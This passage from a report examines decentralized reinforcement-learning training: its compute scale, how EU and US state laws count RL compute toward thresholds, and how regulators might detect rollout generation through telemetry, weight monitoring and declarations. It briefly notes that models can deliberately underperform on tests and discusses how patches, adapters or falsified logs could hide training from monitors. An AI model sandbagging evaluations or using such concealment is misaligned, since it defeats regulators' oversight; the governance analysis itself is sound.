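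Epoch AI used two older networks to judge how long this growth could last. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A 100-day training run at that speed would use 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's hardware and buildings are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. By comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading decentralized AI startups had raised about $145 million.

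Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Even the lower figure seems high if Templar is the starting point, because Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times Templar's speed. However, a factor of about 30 fits a comparison with the largest completed decentralized runs, which used up to 6 × 10^23 operations. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI training, because the calculations are so different.

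Later events complicate the estimate in both directions. Templar's earlier growth may not continue now that Covenant AI, the company behind it, has left Bittensor. On the other hand, Beam needed less pretraining compute than the comparison with frontier data centres might suggest. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, its pretraining took

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

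operations. Over 21.9 days, this averages 1.8 × 10^18 per second, only twice Templar's speed. Templar could perform that many operations in 43 days.

A decentralized run would need more operations to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI notes that using DiLoCo with eight participants is like losing a third of the compute, and that a simple extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies a sixfold increase in operations. That would extend the 43 days to more than eight months.

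Operations per second are a poor guide to how many rollouts a network could generate, because decoding depends mainly on memory. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Based on ECHO-2's test with a 32-billion-parameter model, 280,000 RTX 5090s could replace about 37,000 H100s for generating rollouts. This is an upper limit, since Folding@home's GPUs were older and many had too little memory for such a model.

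Idle data-centre GPUs might be a better source of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. It expects decentralized projects to get access to only a fraction of the rest.

### From a narrow field to the frontier

The evidence is strongest for gains in small and medium-sized models, in fields where a program can check the answers. Grail's large gains in mathematics and programming are the best example so far. INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence because its gains were small, and Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which it seemed to do worse than its base model.

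Gains in one field don't reliably carry over to others. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many unrelated tasks one got better while the other got worse. The results were more encouraging for Beam, which trained on a wider range of tasks. Its score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks. A project with a narrow set of tasks should therefore also check whether its model has got worse at other tasks.

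Matching the best open models is possible in principle, but no decentralized project has done it. Such a project could start from one of those models instead of repeating its pretraining, but it would need workers that can hold hundreds of billions of parameters. Beam's campaign had up to 8,576 GPUs for rollouts. Matching their memory bandwidth would take about 38,000 RTX 5090s, without counting the delays from splitting each copy of the model across many cards. Eight-GPU servers from several data centres would be more practical than gaming cards. The project would also need a large trainer and a broad supply of good tasks. Prime Intellect chose a single cluster to train its own 106-billion-parameter model.

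Reaching the frontier is much less likely. A project that downloaded the best open model would start about four months behind, and the leading developers would keep improving their models while it trained. They also have more computing power, better connections between their training machines, and the money to buy or build tasks. Scattered rollout generation reduces the need for GPUs in one place, but it does little to remove the leading developers' other advantages.

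## How legal compute thresholds count reinforcement learning on an open model

Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which developers have extra duties. A project that trains a downloaded model further can improve it a great deal without crossing the threshold, because the added training can take a small fraction of the computation used in pretraining. How close the model comes to the threshold depends on which computation each law counts. The table compares the EU AI Act with two American state laws that have very similar definitions, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

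| Question | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold for the most advanced models? | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Does reinforcement learning count? | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Do generated rollouts count? | Apparently yes for the 10^25 threshold, including discarded ones; unclear for some other tests | Not specified |
| Does the base model's compute count? | Yes for the 10^25 threshold | Yes |
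| Who is the developer if many people supply machines? | Usually the coordinator | Whoever trained the model or started its training |

### Three tests in the EU

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies those rules. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They contain three tests:

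- A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Commission presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.
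- Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

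The Commission counts different operations for different tests. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the operations used to generate that data count, including those for data the developer discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. Rollouts are synthetic data, so this rule appears to cover them, including groups whose rollouts all receive the same score.

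For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition, which counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The trainer's work clearly qualifies. Rollout generation might not, because the rule about synthetic data is part of the broader definition, of cumulative compute. This matters for the one-third test because most open models small enough for volunteers to run are in the category without systemic risk.

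Some of a run's other work doesn't count under either definition. The European Commission excludes evaluations, the training of separate reward models, and calculations repeated to save memory, such as those INTELLECT-2's trainer performed. It doesn't mention validators. Their prefill passes resemble an evaluation because they don't improve the model, but a run with untrusted workers isn't safe without them. Operations count equally at any precision, so a rollout in FP8 counts as much as one in BF16.

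Developers may choose how to estimate the total, as long as they expect the estimate to be within 30% of the true figure. One method multiplies the number of chips by their time in use, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Including that share avoids counting idle arithmetic units as working. An organiser may not know the share for volunteers' machines, but can estimate compute from the number of tokens instead. This estimate would be too high for any rollout that an operator had secretly generated with a smaller model.

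### Whose reinforcement learning it is

The legal effect of further training can depend on who does it. If the original developer continues to train its own model, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. The new compute is added to the compute already used, and the developer must keep monitoring the total after release. If it becomes clear that the total will pass 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

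An outsider who downloads the model has no such duties until the compute used to modify it exceeds a third of the compute used to train the original. Anyone who starts from existing weights must count the compute that produced them toward the cumulative total, but only a provider has to act on that total. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 operations and an outsider adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the modification is less than a third of the original. By these two tests alone, neither the original developer nor the outsider has to notify the Commission. The one-third mark is only indicative, so the Commission could treat the outsider as a provider if the model had changed significantly. It can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk regardless of its compute.

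If the outsider doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead of a third of that compute. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so the base model's compute and the reinforcement learning both count. The statute doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning includes generating the rollouts, and it has no rule for discarded ones.

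A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The definition is less clear for someone who adds a short training run to another company's frontier model. The resulting model is above the threshold, but the person who modified it may not have "used" 10^26 operations. The most extensive duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, a figure few volunteer projects will come near.

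New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, but amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's, so it should treat reinforcement learning in much the same way as California's law does.

### How many RL steps it takes

A worked example shows how far a typical run is from these thresholds. It uses a dense model with N = 32 billion parameters, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Each RL step uses 4,096 rollouts of 6,000 tokens, about 24.6 million tokens in all, and the trainer uses every rollout once. With two operations per parameter for generating a token and six for training on it,

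$$C_{\mathrm{pretraining}} = 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

$$C_{\mathrm{step}} = (2+6) \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (24.6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{18}$$

A third of the pretraining compute is about 1.15 × 10^24 operations. The cumulative thresholds include pretraining, so 6.5 × 10^24 operations remain before the model reaches 10^25. The last column assumes 22 minutes per RL step, as in one of INTELLECT-2's runs.

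| Threshold | Operations counted per RL step | RL steps needed | Time at INTELLECT-2's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of pretraining | Generation and training, 6.3 × 10^18 | 183,000 | 7.7 years |
| One third of pretraining | Training only, 4.7 × 10^18 | 244,000 | 10 years |
| 10^25 in total | Generation and training, 6.3 × 10^18 | 1.04 million | 44 years |
| 10^25 in total | The same, with 4.5 times as much generation as training, 2.6 × 10^19 | 252,000 | 10.5 years |
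| 10^26 in total | Generation and training, 6.3 × 10^18 | 15.3 million | 640 years |

The fourth row uses the ratio that Jaghouar and colleagues reported for INTELLECT-2. If discarded rollouts caused that ratio, counting them would bring the 10^25 threshold about four times closer. If idle chips caused it, the third row is the better estimate.

DeepSeek's run had 650 RL steps. In this example, 650 steps would take 4.1 × 10^21 operations, or 0.12% of pretraining. A larger network could finish more quickly or use bigger batches, so tokens are a better measure of the distance than years. If D_RL is the number of tokens in the rollouts and D_pre the number in pretraining, the run reaches the one-third mark when

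$$8N\,D_{\mathrm{RL}} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6N\,D_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\mathrm{RL}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,D_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a dense model of any size pretrained on 18 trillion tokens reaches the threshold after 4.5 trillion tokens of rollouts, or 6 trillion if generation compute doesn't count.

The fixed threshold that applies when the base model's training compute is unknown is much stricter. It is a third of 10^23 operations, which equals 5,300 of these RL steps, or 7,100 if generation doesn't count. That many steps would take three to four months at INTELLECT-2's pace. This threshold wouldn't apply here, because anyone who knows the base model's size and number of pretraining tokens can estimate its compute. But two similar models could have thresholds that differ 35-fold only because one developer published those numbers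 and the other didn't.

Large developers are much closer to the thresholds. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and its reinforcement learning took up to 2.2 times as many GPU-hours. At the same average speed per chip, reinforcement learning would have added up to 7.3 × 10^24 operations, for a total of up to about 1.06 × 10^25. The true total is probably below 10^25, because chips calculate more slowly during decoding. But whether a model like this passes the threshold could depend on how a regulator counts rollouts.

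### Disagreement about what should count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes instead counting any computation that updates the final model's weights directly or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study applies this rule to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

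By the same reasoning, rollouts from the current policy count, but reusable synthetic data doesn't, because other developers could train on it too. The proposal also leaves out any output that never enters a gradient calculation, so it would exclude the discarded rollouts that the Commission's guidelines include. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, similarly recommends leaving out discarded versions or branches of a model, though these aren't the same as discarded rollouts.

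Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. In the worked example, reinforcement learning would stay below that share for about 137,000 steps. This would save small projects a lot of paperwork, but a regulator would have no detailed record of the stage that produced most recent gains in reasoning.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these counts, even for DeepSeek, which has published more about its training than most leading developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, and Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining. These figures don't contradict each other because they describe different models and stages. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report one estimate based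 on hardware and another based on parameters and tokens. In 23 cases where both were available, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

### Responsibility among many contributors

When a group develops a model together, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it may decide case by case that the group is the provider. In deciding whether the original provider or someone else modified a model, the Commission may treat control of the weights as an important factor. For INTELLECT-2, both criteria point to Prime Intellect, because the company ran the trainer, assigned the work and released the model. The volunteers supplied computing power, much as a cloud company does, and did not decide what the model learned.

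Projects that share rollouts among separately trained models are harder to assess. Each participant controls its own weights, so the one-third test presumably applies to each model separately. It is less clear who should count the operations used to generate a borrowed rollout. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. This exception might cover a pool of rollouts that anyone can read, but probably not one open only to members. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, a participant would count its own rollouts but probably not borrowed ones, because those don't depend on the state of its model.

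Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse, calling training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates several sites and "decentralised" if a community supplies the machines without a central coordinator. INTELLECT-2 fits neither definition completely, because it had community machines and a central coordinator. No project had achieved a fully decentralised network when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, but they said one might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If participants run the trainer jointly and release the weights anonymously, a regulator may find nobody who fits that description.

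A company that builds a product on such a model would still be responsible for the product. The European Commission also makes that company responsible for the model in one case, when the original developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU. The duties can therefore move to someone a regulator can reach, but a network's anonymity alone wouldn't trigger the rule.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If a network passed the one-third mark with an open model that didn't have systemic risk, its main new duties would therefore concern its data rather than the model's capabilities.

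### Whether thresholds still work

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that pretraining compute was a reasonable measure of capability when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then took 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, which regulators often don't count. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) raises the same problem with the one-third test, reporting cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed an open-weight model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The 0.12% in the worked example fits this criticism.

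The best defence of the current rules is that a large improvement doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. A 32-billion-parameter model that has become much better at mathematics may still be far behind the most advanced models, which the 10^25 threshold is meant to identify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can adapt models freely. This defence is weaker when the base model is close to the frontier. A short run could then produce capabilities that the original developer never tested, and the person who added them might have no duty to test them either.

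Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. To cover 650 RL steps in the worked example, a rule for modifications would have to start at about 4 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/24 of the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. Such a rule would also cover a lot of harmless fine-tuning, because training that improves a customer-service chatbot can use as many operations as training that creates a risky skill.

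Supporters of compute thresholds see them as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can estimate compute before training begins, that outsiders can check it without seeing company secrets, and that using it as the criterion concentrates regulation on the developers with the most money. They would use thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 already covers too many older models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) accepts thresholds as a first screening but considers them insufficient, partly because they ignore the compute a model uses after release.

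A screening rule also depends on knowing who has enough computing power to cross the threshold. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears about scattered training are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models. The article adds that reinforcement learning could change this because its machines need to communicate less. Even so, a list of those companies shows fairly well who can train a frontier model from scratch, but it leaves out others who can improve one after downloading it. Any compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary developers will miss them too.

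A more direct approach would base legal duties on what a model can do, which would cover a dangerous capability however little compute had produced it. But regulators can measure a capability only once it exists, and models can deliberately do badly on tests. Regulators also can't test every modified version of every open model, so they would still need a way to choose which ones to examine, and compute is one of the few measures available in advance.

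Rules could instead apply to developers above a certain size, as California's partly do through a revenue test. A large company would then have the same duties for a model whether its capabilities came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, and it couldn't avoid them by disputing how to count rollouts. However, an open network may have almost no revenue, and a size test would then miss it even if it produced a very capable model.

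The rules could also apply to reinforcement learning runs themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Requiring one during training would address new capabilities as they emerge, before anyone releases the model. The rule would still have to define a frontier run. A definition based on the run's own compute could miss a short run on a very capable base model, so the base model's tested capabilities would be a better starting point. Someone would also have to be able to make the safety case and stop the run. A company with one trainer could do both, as could an organiser like Prime Intellect, but a network in which nobody controls the weights could not.

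## Telling rollout generation apart from ordinary inference

A law that counts rollouts as training works only if someone can recognise them. On a single GPU, generating a rollout and answering a chatbot user involve the same computation, prefill and decoding, and neither needs gradients or an optimizer. If the model, prompt and sampling settings are the same, an observer can't tell from the computation whether the text will go to a person or to a trainer, and has to look at what happens around the computation instead.

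### Six signs of rollout work

- The weights change on a schedule. INTELLECT-2's trainer finished a new version about every 22 minutes, while a product may keep the same weights for weeks.
- The worker answers each prompt many times (16 times in INTELLECT-2).
- The prompts come from a set of tasks, not from users.
- The worker records the probability of each token it picks.
- All the text goes back to one destination, the trainer or the validators in front of it.
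- No user is waiting, so the worker can run large batches day and night.

A machine may be generating rollouts even if one of these signs is missing. INTELLECT-2's trainer calculated the token probabilities itself, so the machines generating rollouts didn't need to send them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with one rollout per prompt instead of several. Agentic rollouts exchange data with sandboxes as well as with the trainer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of Swiss open models, describes scoring rollouts with programs on a separate cluster of ordinary processors, where an observer of the GPUs wouldn't see them.

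### What each observer can see

The machine's owner sees the most if they also run the software. INTELLECT-2's volunteers, for example, installed the worker program themselves and knew what it was for. An owner who rents out a machine to strangers can measure its power use, memory and traffic, but may have no right to read the tenant's files.

A cloud provider knows from its billing data how many chips a customer rents and whether a fast network connects them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), customers who rent large numbers of chips with such a network are much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. Rollout workers don't need fast links to each other, so checking for this combination would tend to miss them.

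The traffic a network operator sees is usually encrypted, but it still reveals the size, timing and addresses of transfers. An INTELLECT-2 worker that downloaded every new version of the model would receive 62 GB every 22 minutes, an average of 47 MB per second, and send back far less. A chatbot's server downloads its model once and then exchanges small messages with many users.

If the workers are spread over several providers, each provider sees only some of these downloads. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a training run split between providers, but that detection will be difficult unless the providers share information.

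An inspector with complete logs could check all six signs. Network taps, which record traffic, can supply some of this evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would capture new weights sent to remote workers, but not weights that move between a trainer and workers in the same building. To capture those, the inspector would also need taps on the internal network.

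### Four hard cases

The table shows how often each sign would typically appear in four kinds of work that aren't reinforcement learning rollouts.

| Sign | Synthetic data generation | Large evaluation | Batch processing for customers | Product whose conversations later become training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change on a schedule | No | Only when testing successive versions | Rarely | With each release |
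| Many answers per prompt | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Prompts from a task set | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Token probabilities recorded | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| One destination | Yes | Yes | One per customer | No |
| No user waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Synthetic data generation can show every sign of rollout generation except changing weights. SYNTHETIC-2 used volunteers' machines and a set of tasks, much like INTELLECT-2, but its models stayed the same throughout. The boundary is also gradual, because a developer who generates a large dataset, trains on it and repeats the process with the improved model is doing something close to reinforcement learning with very long steps. An observer who watched for only a few days might see no change in the weights.

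Large evaluations are harder to tell apart from rollout generation when a developer tests every new version of a model during training, because the weights change on a schedule in both cases. The prompts can help distinguish them, since an evaluation normally repeats the same questions for each version to keep the scores comparable, while a reinforcement learning run draws on a larger pool. An inspector could compare the prompts given to successive versions, but a network operator could not.

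Batch processing usually involves fixed weights and one answer per prompt. The provider can't tell what a customer does with the answers, so if the customer trains a different model on them, the job still looks like ordinary batch processing.

The product's users wait for answers and write their own prompts, so their conversations show almost none of the signs of rollout generation, but the developer may still train on them. The developer may not have decided whether to do so when the model writes an answer, so observing the inference can't show whether the answer will be used for training. The evidence is in the records of what the trainer later used.

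### What patches and adapters hide

Regular weight updates are the most distinctive of the six signs, and they are easy to notice when the full model is broadcast each time. Sending patches instead can make each transfer about a hundred times smaller, which would cut average traffic in the INTELLECT-2 example from 47 megabytes per second to about 0.5. A network operator could still notice many machines receiving a file of similar size at about the same time, but software updates can look similar, so this is weaker evidence than a full copy of a model arriving every 22 minutes.

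An ordinary inference service may load many adapters because each customer has its own version of a model. A single new adapter is therefore weak evidence of rollout generation, and an observer would have to see new versions of the same adapter arrive repeatedly.

For an inspector who can read the weights, the size of the transfer hardly matters. A hash of the complete weights changes even if only one value does. Comparing a random sample of weights before and after a broadcast would usually be enough as well. If a fraction ρ of the weights changed, the chance that a sample of n weights contains no change is

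$$(1-\rho)^n$$

Hu and colleagues found that 0.6% of values changed when measured in BF16. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 weights would miss the update about once in 400 checks. Waiting for several broadcasts would reveal more changes, but not proportionally more, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth broadcast in their test, roughly three quarters of the positions that changed had changed before. The inspector would also have to check any adapters, since those leave the original weights unchanged.

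*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists monitoring weights in memory for changes as a possible way to detect training, and estimates that the method could be ready within three years. Such a monitor would raise a false alarm on a rollout worker, which receives new weights from outside but does no training itself. To avoid this, the monitor would have to distinguish weights the machine received from weights its GPU updated.

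### Experiments on classifying workloads

Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia GPUs, which track measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was doing the work its operator had declared. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between machines.

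| Study | Test conditions | What counted as inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at a time | Text, image and speech models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from all other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one H200, with 17 language models | Prefill only | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
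| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200, with a 168-million-parameter model | Prefill and decoding | Detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Two machines with two A100s each | Text, image and video generation | About 1 gigabyte per second for training and 10 kilobytes per second for inference |

None of the four studies tested rollouts from reinforcement learning. Their good results also depend on parts of training that a rollout worker doesn't perform. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies partly on the extra energy that the backward pass uses, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update made training stand out most. These detectors should therefore classify a machine that only generates rollouts as doing inference, which is correct for the task they were built for.

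In some systems that Hu and colleagues describe, the same GPUs alternate between generating rollouts and training on them. A detector should notice the training phases on those GPUs, but a volunteer's machine that only generates rollouts has no training phases to detect.

Rollouts may look less like training than other inference does. Rahman and Tajdari compared how many operations different programs perform per byte read from memory. About 35% of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training, and prefill in FP32 matched it almost exactly. Decoding remained limited by memory. A rollout worker spends most of its time decoding, so by this measure it resembles training less than a chatbot processing long documents does.

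Kimpson's monitor needs no examples of violations because it learns only from recordings of permitted work. But if an operator declares decoding as its permitted work, rollout generation would presumably pass, because it is decoding. The monitor also depends on good recordings. When they didn't include an idle GPU, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without any warning. Running known training to check that the alarm goes off exposes only some of these faults, because a monitor can detect undisguised training and still miss hidden training.

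Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates, if one GPU in 100 is training, about three quarters of the flagged GPUs will be doing something else. Detection also fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises that were new to the classifier. The method needs counters that the operator can't falsify, which Rahman and Tajdari say would require additional hardware protection.

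Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider the case where a verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer. Their method sends the GPU calculations and times its responses. A slow response can reveal that the GPU is busy, but not whether it is serving users or generating rollouts.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting the traffic between machines to about 1 megabyte per second, which allows inference but makes ordinary training impractically slow. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so the verifier would need an exception for it. Full weight broadcasts would look like repeated loading of the same model, so the verifier should count the loads. Weight patches might stay below the limit on average, in which case the verifier would need a separate record of weight updates.

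The work closest to the rollout problem tries to distinguish between kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, an earlier system, identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its detailed measurements made programs take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules out continuous use. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that recognised ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but the same architecture can serve users or generate rollouts.

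A proper test would run one model on the same hardware for rollouts and for each of the four hard cases. In a synchronous run, a recording might show activity falling as short rollouts finish, then a pause for new weights and a fresh batch. Asynchronous runs would show this pattern less clearly, because the workers stay busy. In *RL in the Wild*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning workloads to help operators run them efficiently, and such measurements could be a starting point for a detector.

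### Declarations and records

If measurements can't reveal the purpose of a computation, a regulator can require operators to declare it. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests having cloud providers collect these declarations from customers and compare them with what they observe. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* describes a scheduler that already uses a job's type to label it as building, training or deploying models. Administrators can change which label each type gets. None of these labels is specific to rollouts, and a rollout worker submitted as an inference job could be labeled as deployment.

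*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a stricter condition, that any model used for large-scale inference must have a declared training history. This would suit rollouts well, because each version of the policy comes from a training step that the developer would have to declare. It would also produce a lot of records, since there would be about 65 policy versions a day at INTELLECT-2's pace.

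Under the same proposal, verifiers would rerun part of the recorded work to check the declarations. As with TOPLOC, the check would need a tolerance for rounding, so it might not detect a single small update. After hundreds of updates, the text should no longer match the declared weights.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further, with records that could identify every forward pass and show when and on what hardware it ran. Verifiers would check a random sample. These records would contain business secrets and customer data, so the proposal restricts what verifiers receive.

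Ansari points out that monitoring inference reduces privacy more than monitoring training, because inspecting individual queries can expose what users ask. Ansari also explains that rules requiring cloud providers to know their customers are harder to apply to inference, since it consists of huge numbers of small requests. Rollout generation is an exception because one customer may keep many GPUs busy for weeks, making that customer about as easy to identify as one who is training a model.

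A verifier could learn most of what it needs without reading any text. The operator could log a hash of the weights each time they change, and record each prompt only as a hash made with a secret key. The log would show how often the weights changed, how many answers each prompt received and whether prompts repeated between versions. It could still reveal commercial information, such as how quickly a company updates its models, and it would be useless if the operator could falsify it.

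The kind of trusted hardware that can check rollouts could also protect such a log. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes using this hardware to verify claims about how a data centre operates. An article in Lawfare suggests that rival states could use cryptography to prove they had run an agreed check on private data, without revealing the data.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for compartmentalization, which inference naturally has and frontier training lacks. Rollout workers complicate this distinction because they work independently of each other, as inference servers do, but need new weights from a trainer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that much of reinforcement learning is inference and needs little communication, but that rules allowing only inference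 could make it difficult to deliver new weights frequently.

These proposals mainly concern data centres. Rahman and Tajdari tested three consumer GPUs successfully, but note that governance proposals generally don't cover such hardware. Monitoring people's home computers would also be a serious intrusion and would mostly detect games and private use.

For a project like INTELLECT-2, putting the duty on whoever runs the trainer would be more practical. The trainer receives the rollouts, performs optimizer updates that existing detectors can recognise, and produces the new weights. Its operator must already track which machine generated which rollout to check the work and exclude cheats. A declaration based on those records would also cover the product whose conversations become training data, because the developer knows which conversations it used. This approach would be much harder to apply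 to people who train separate models and exchange rollouts as text, since every participant's home computer is then a trainer.
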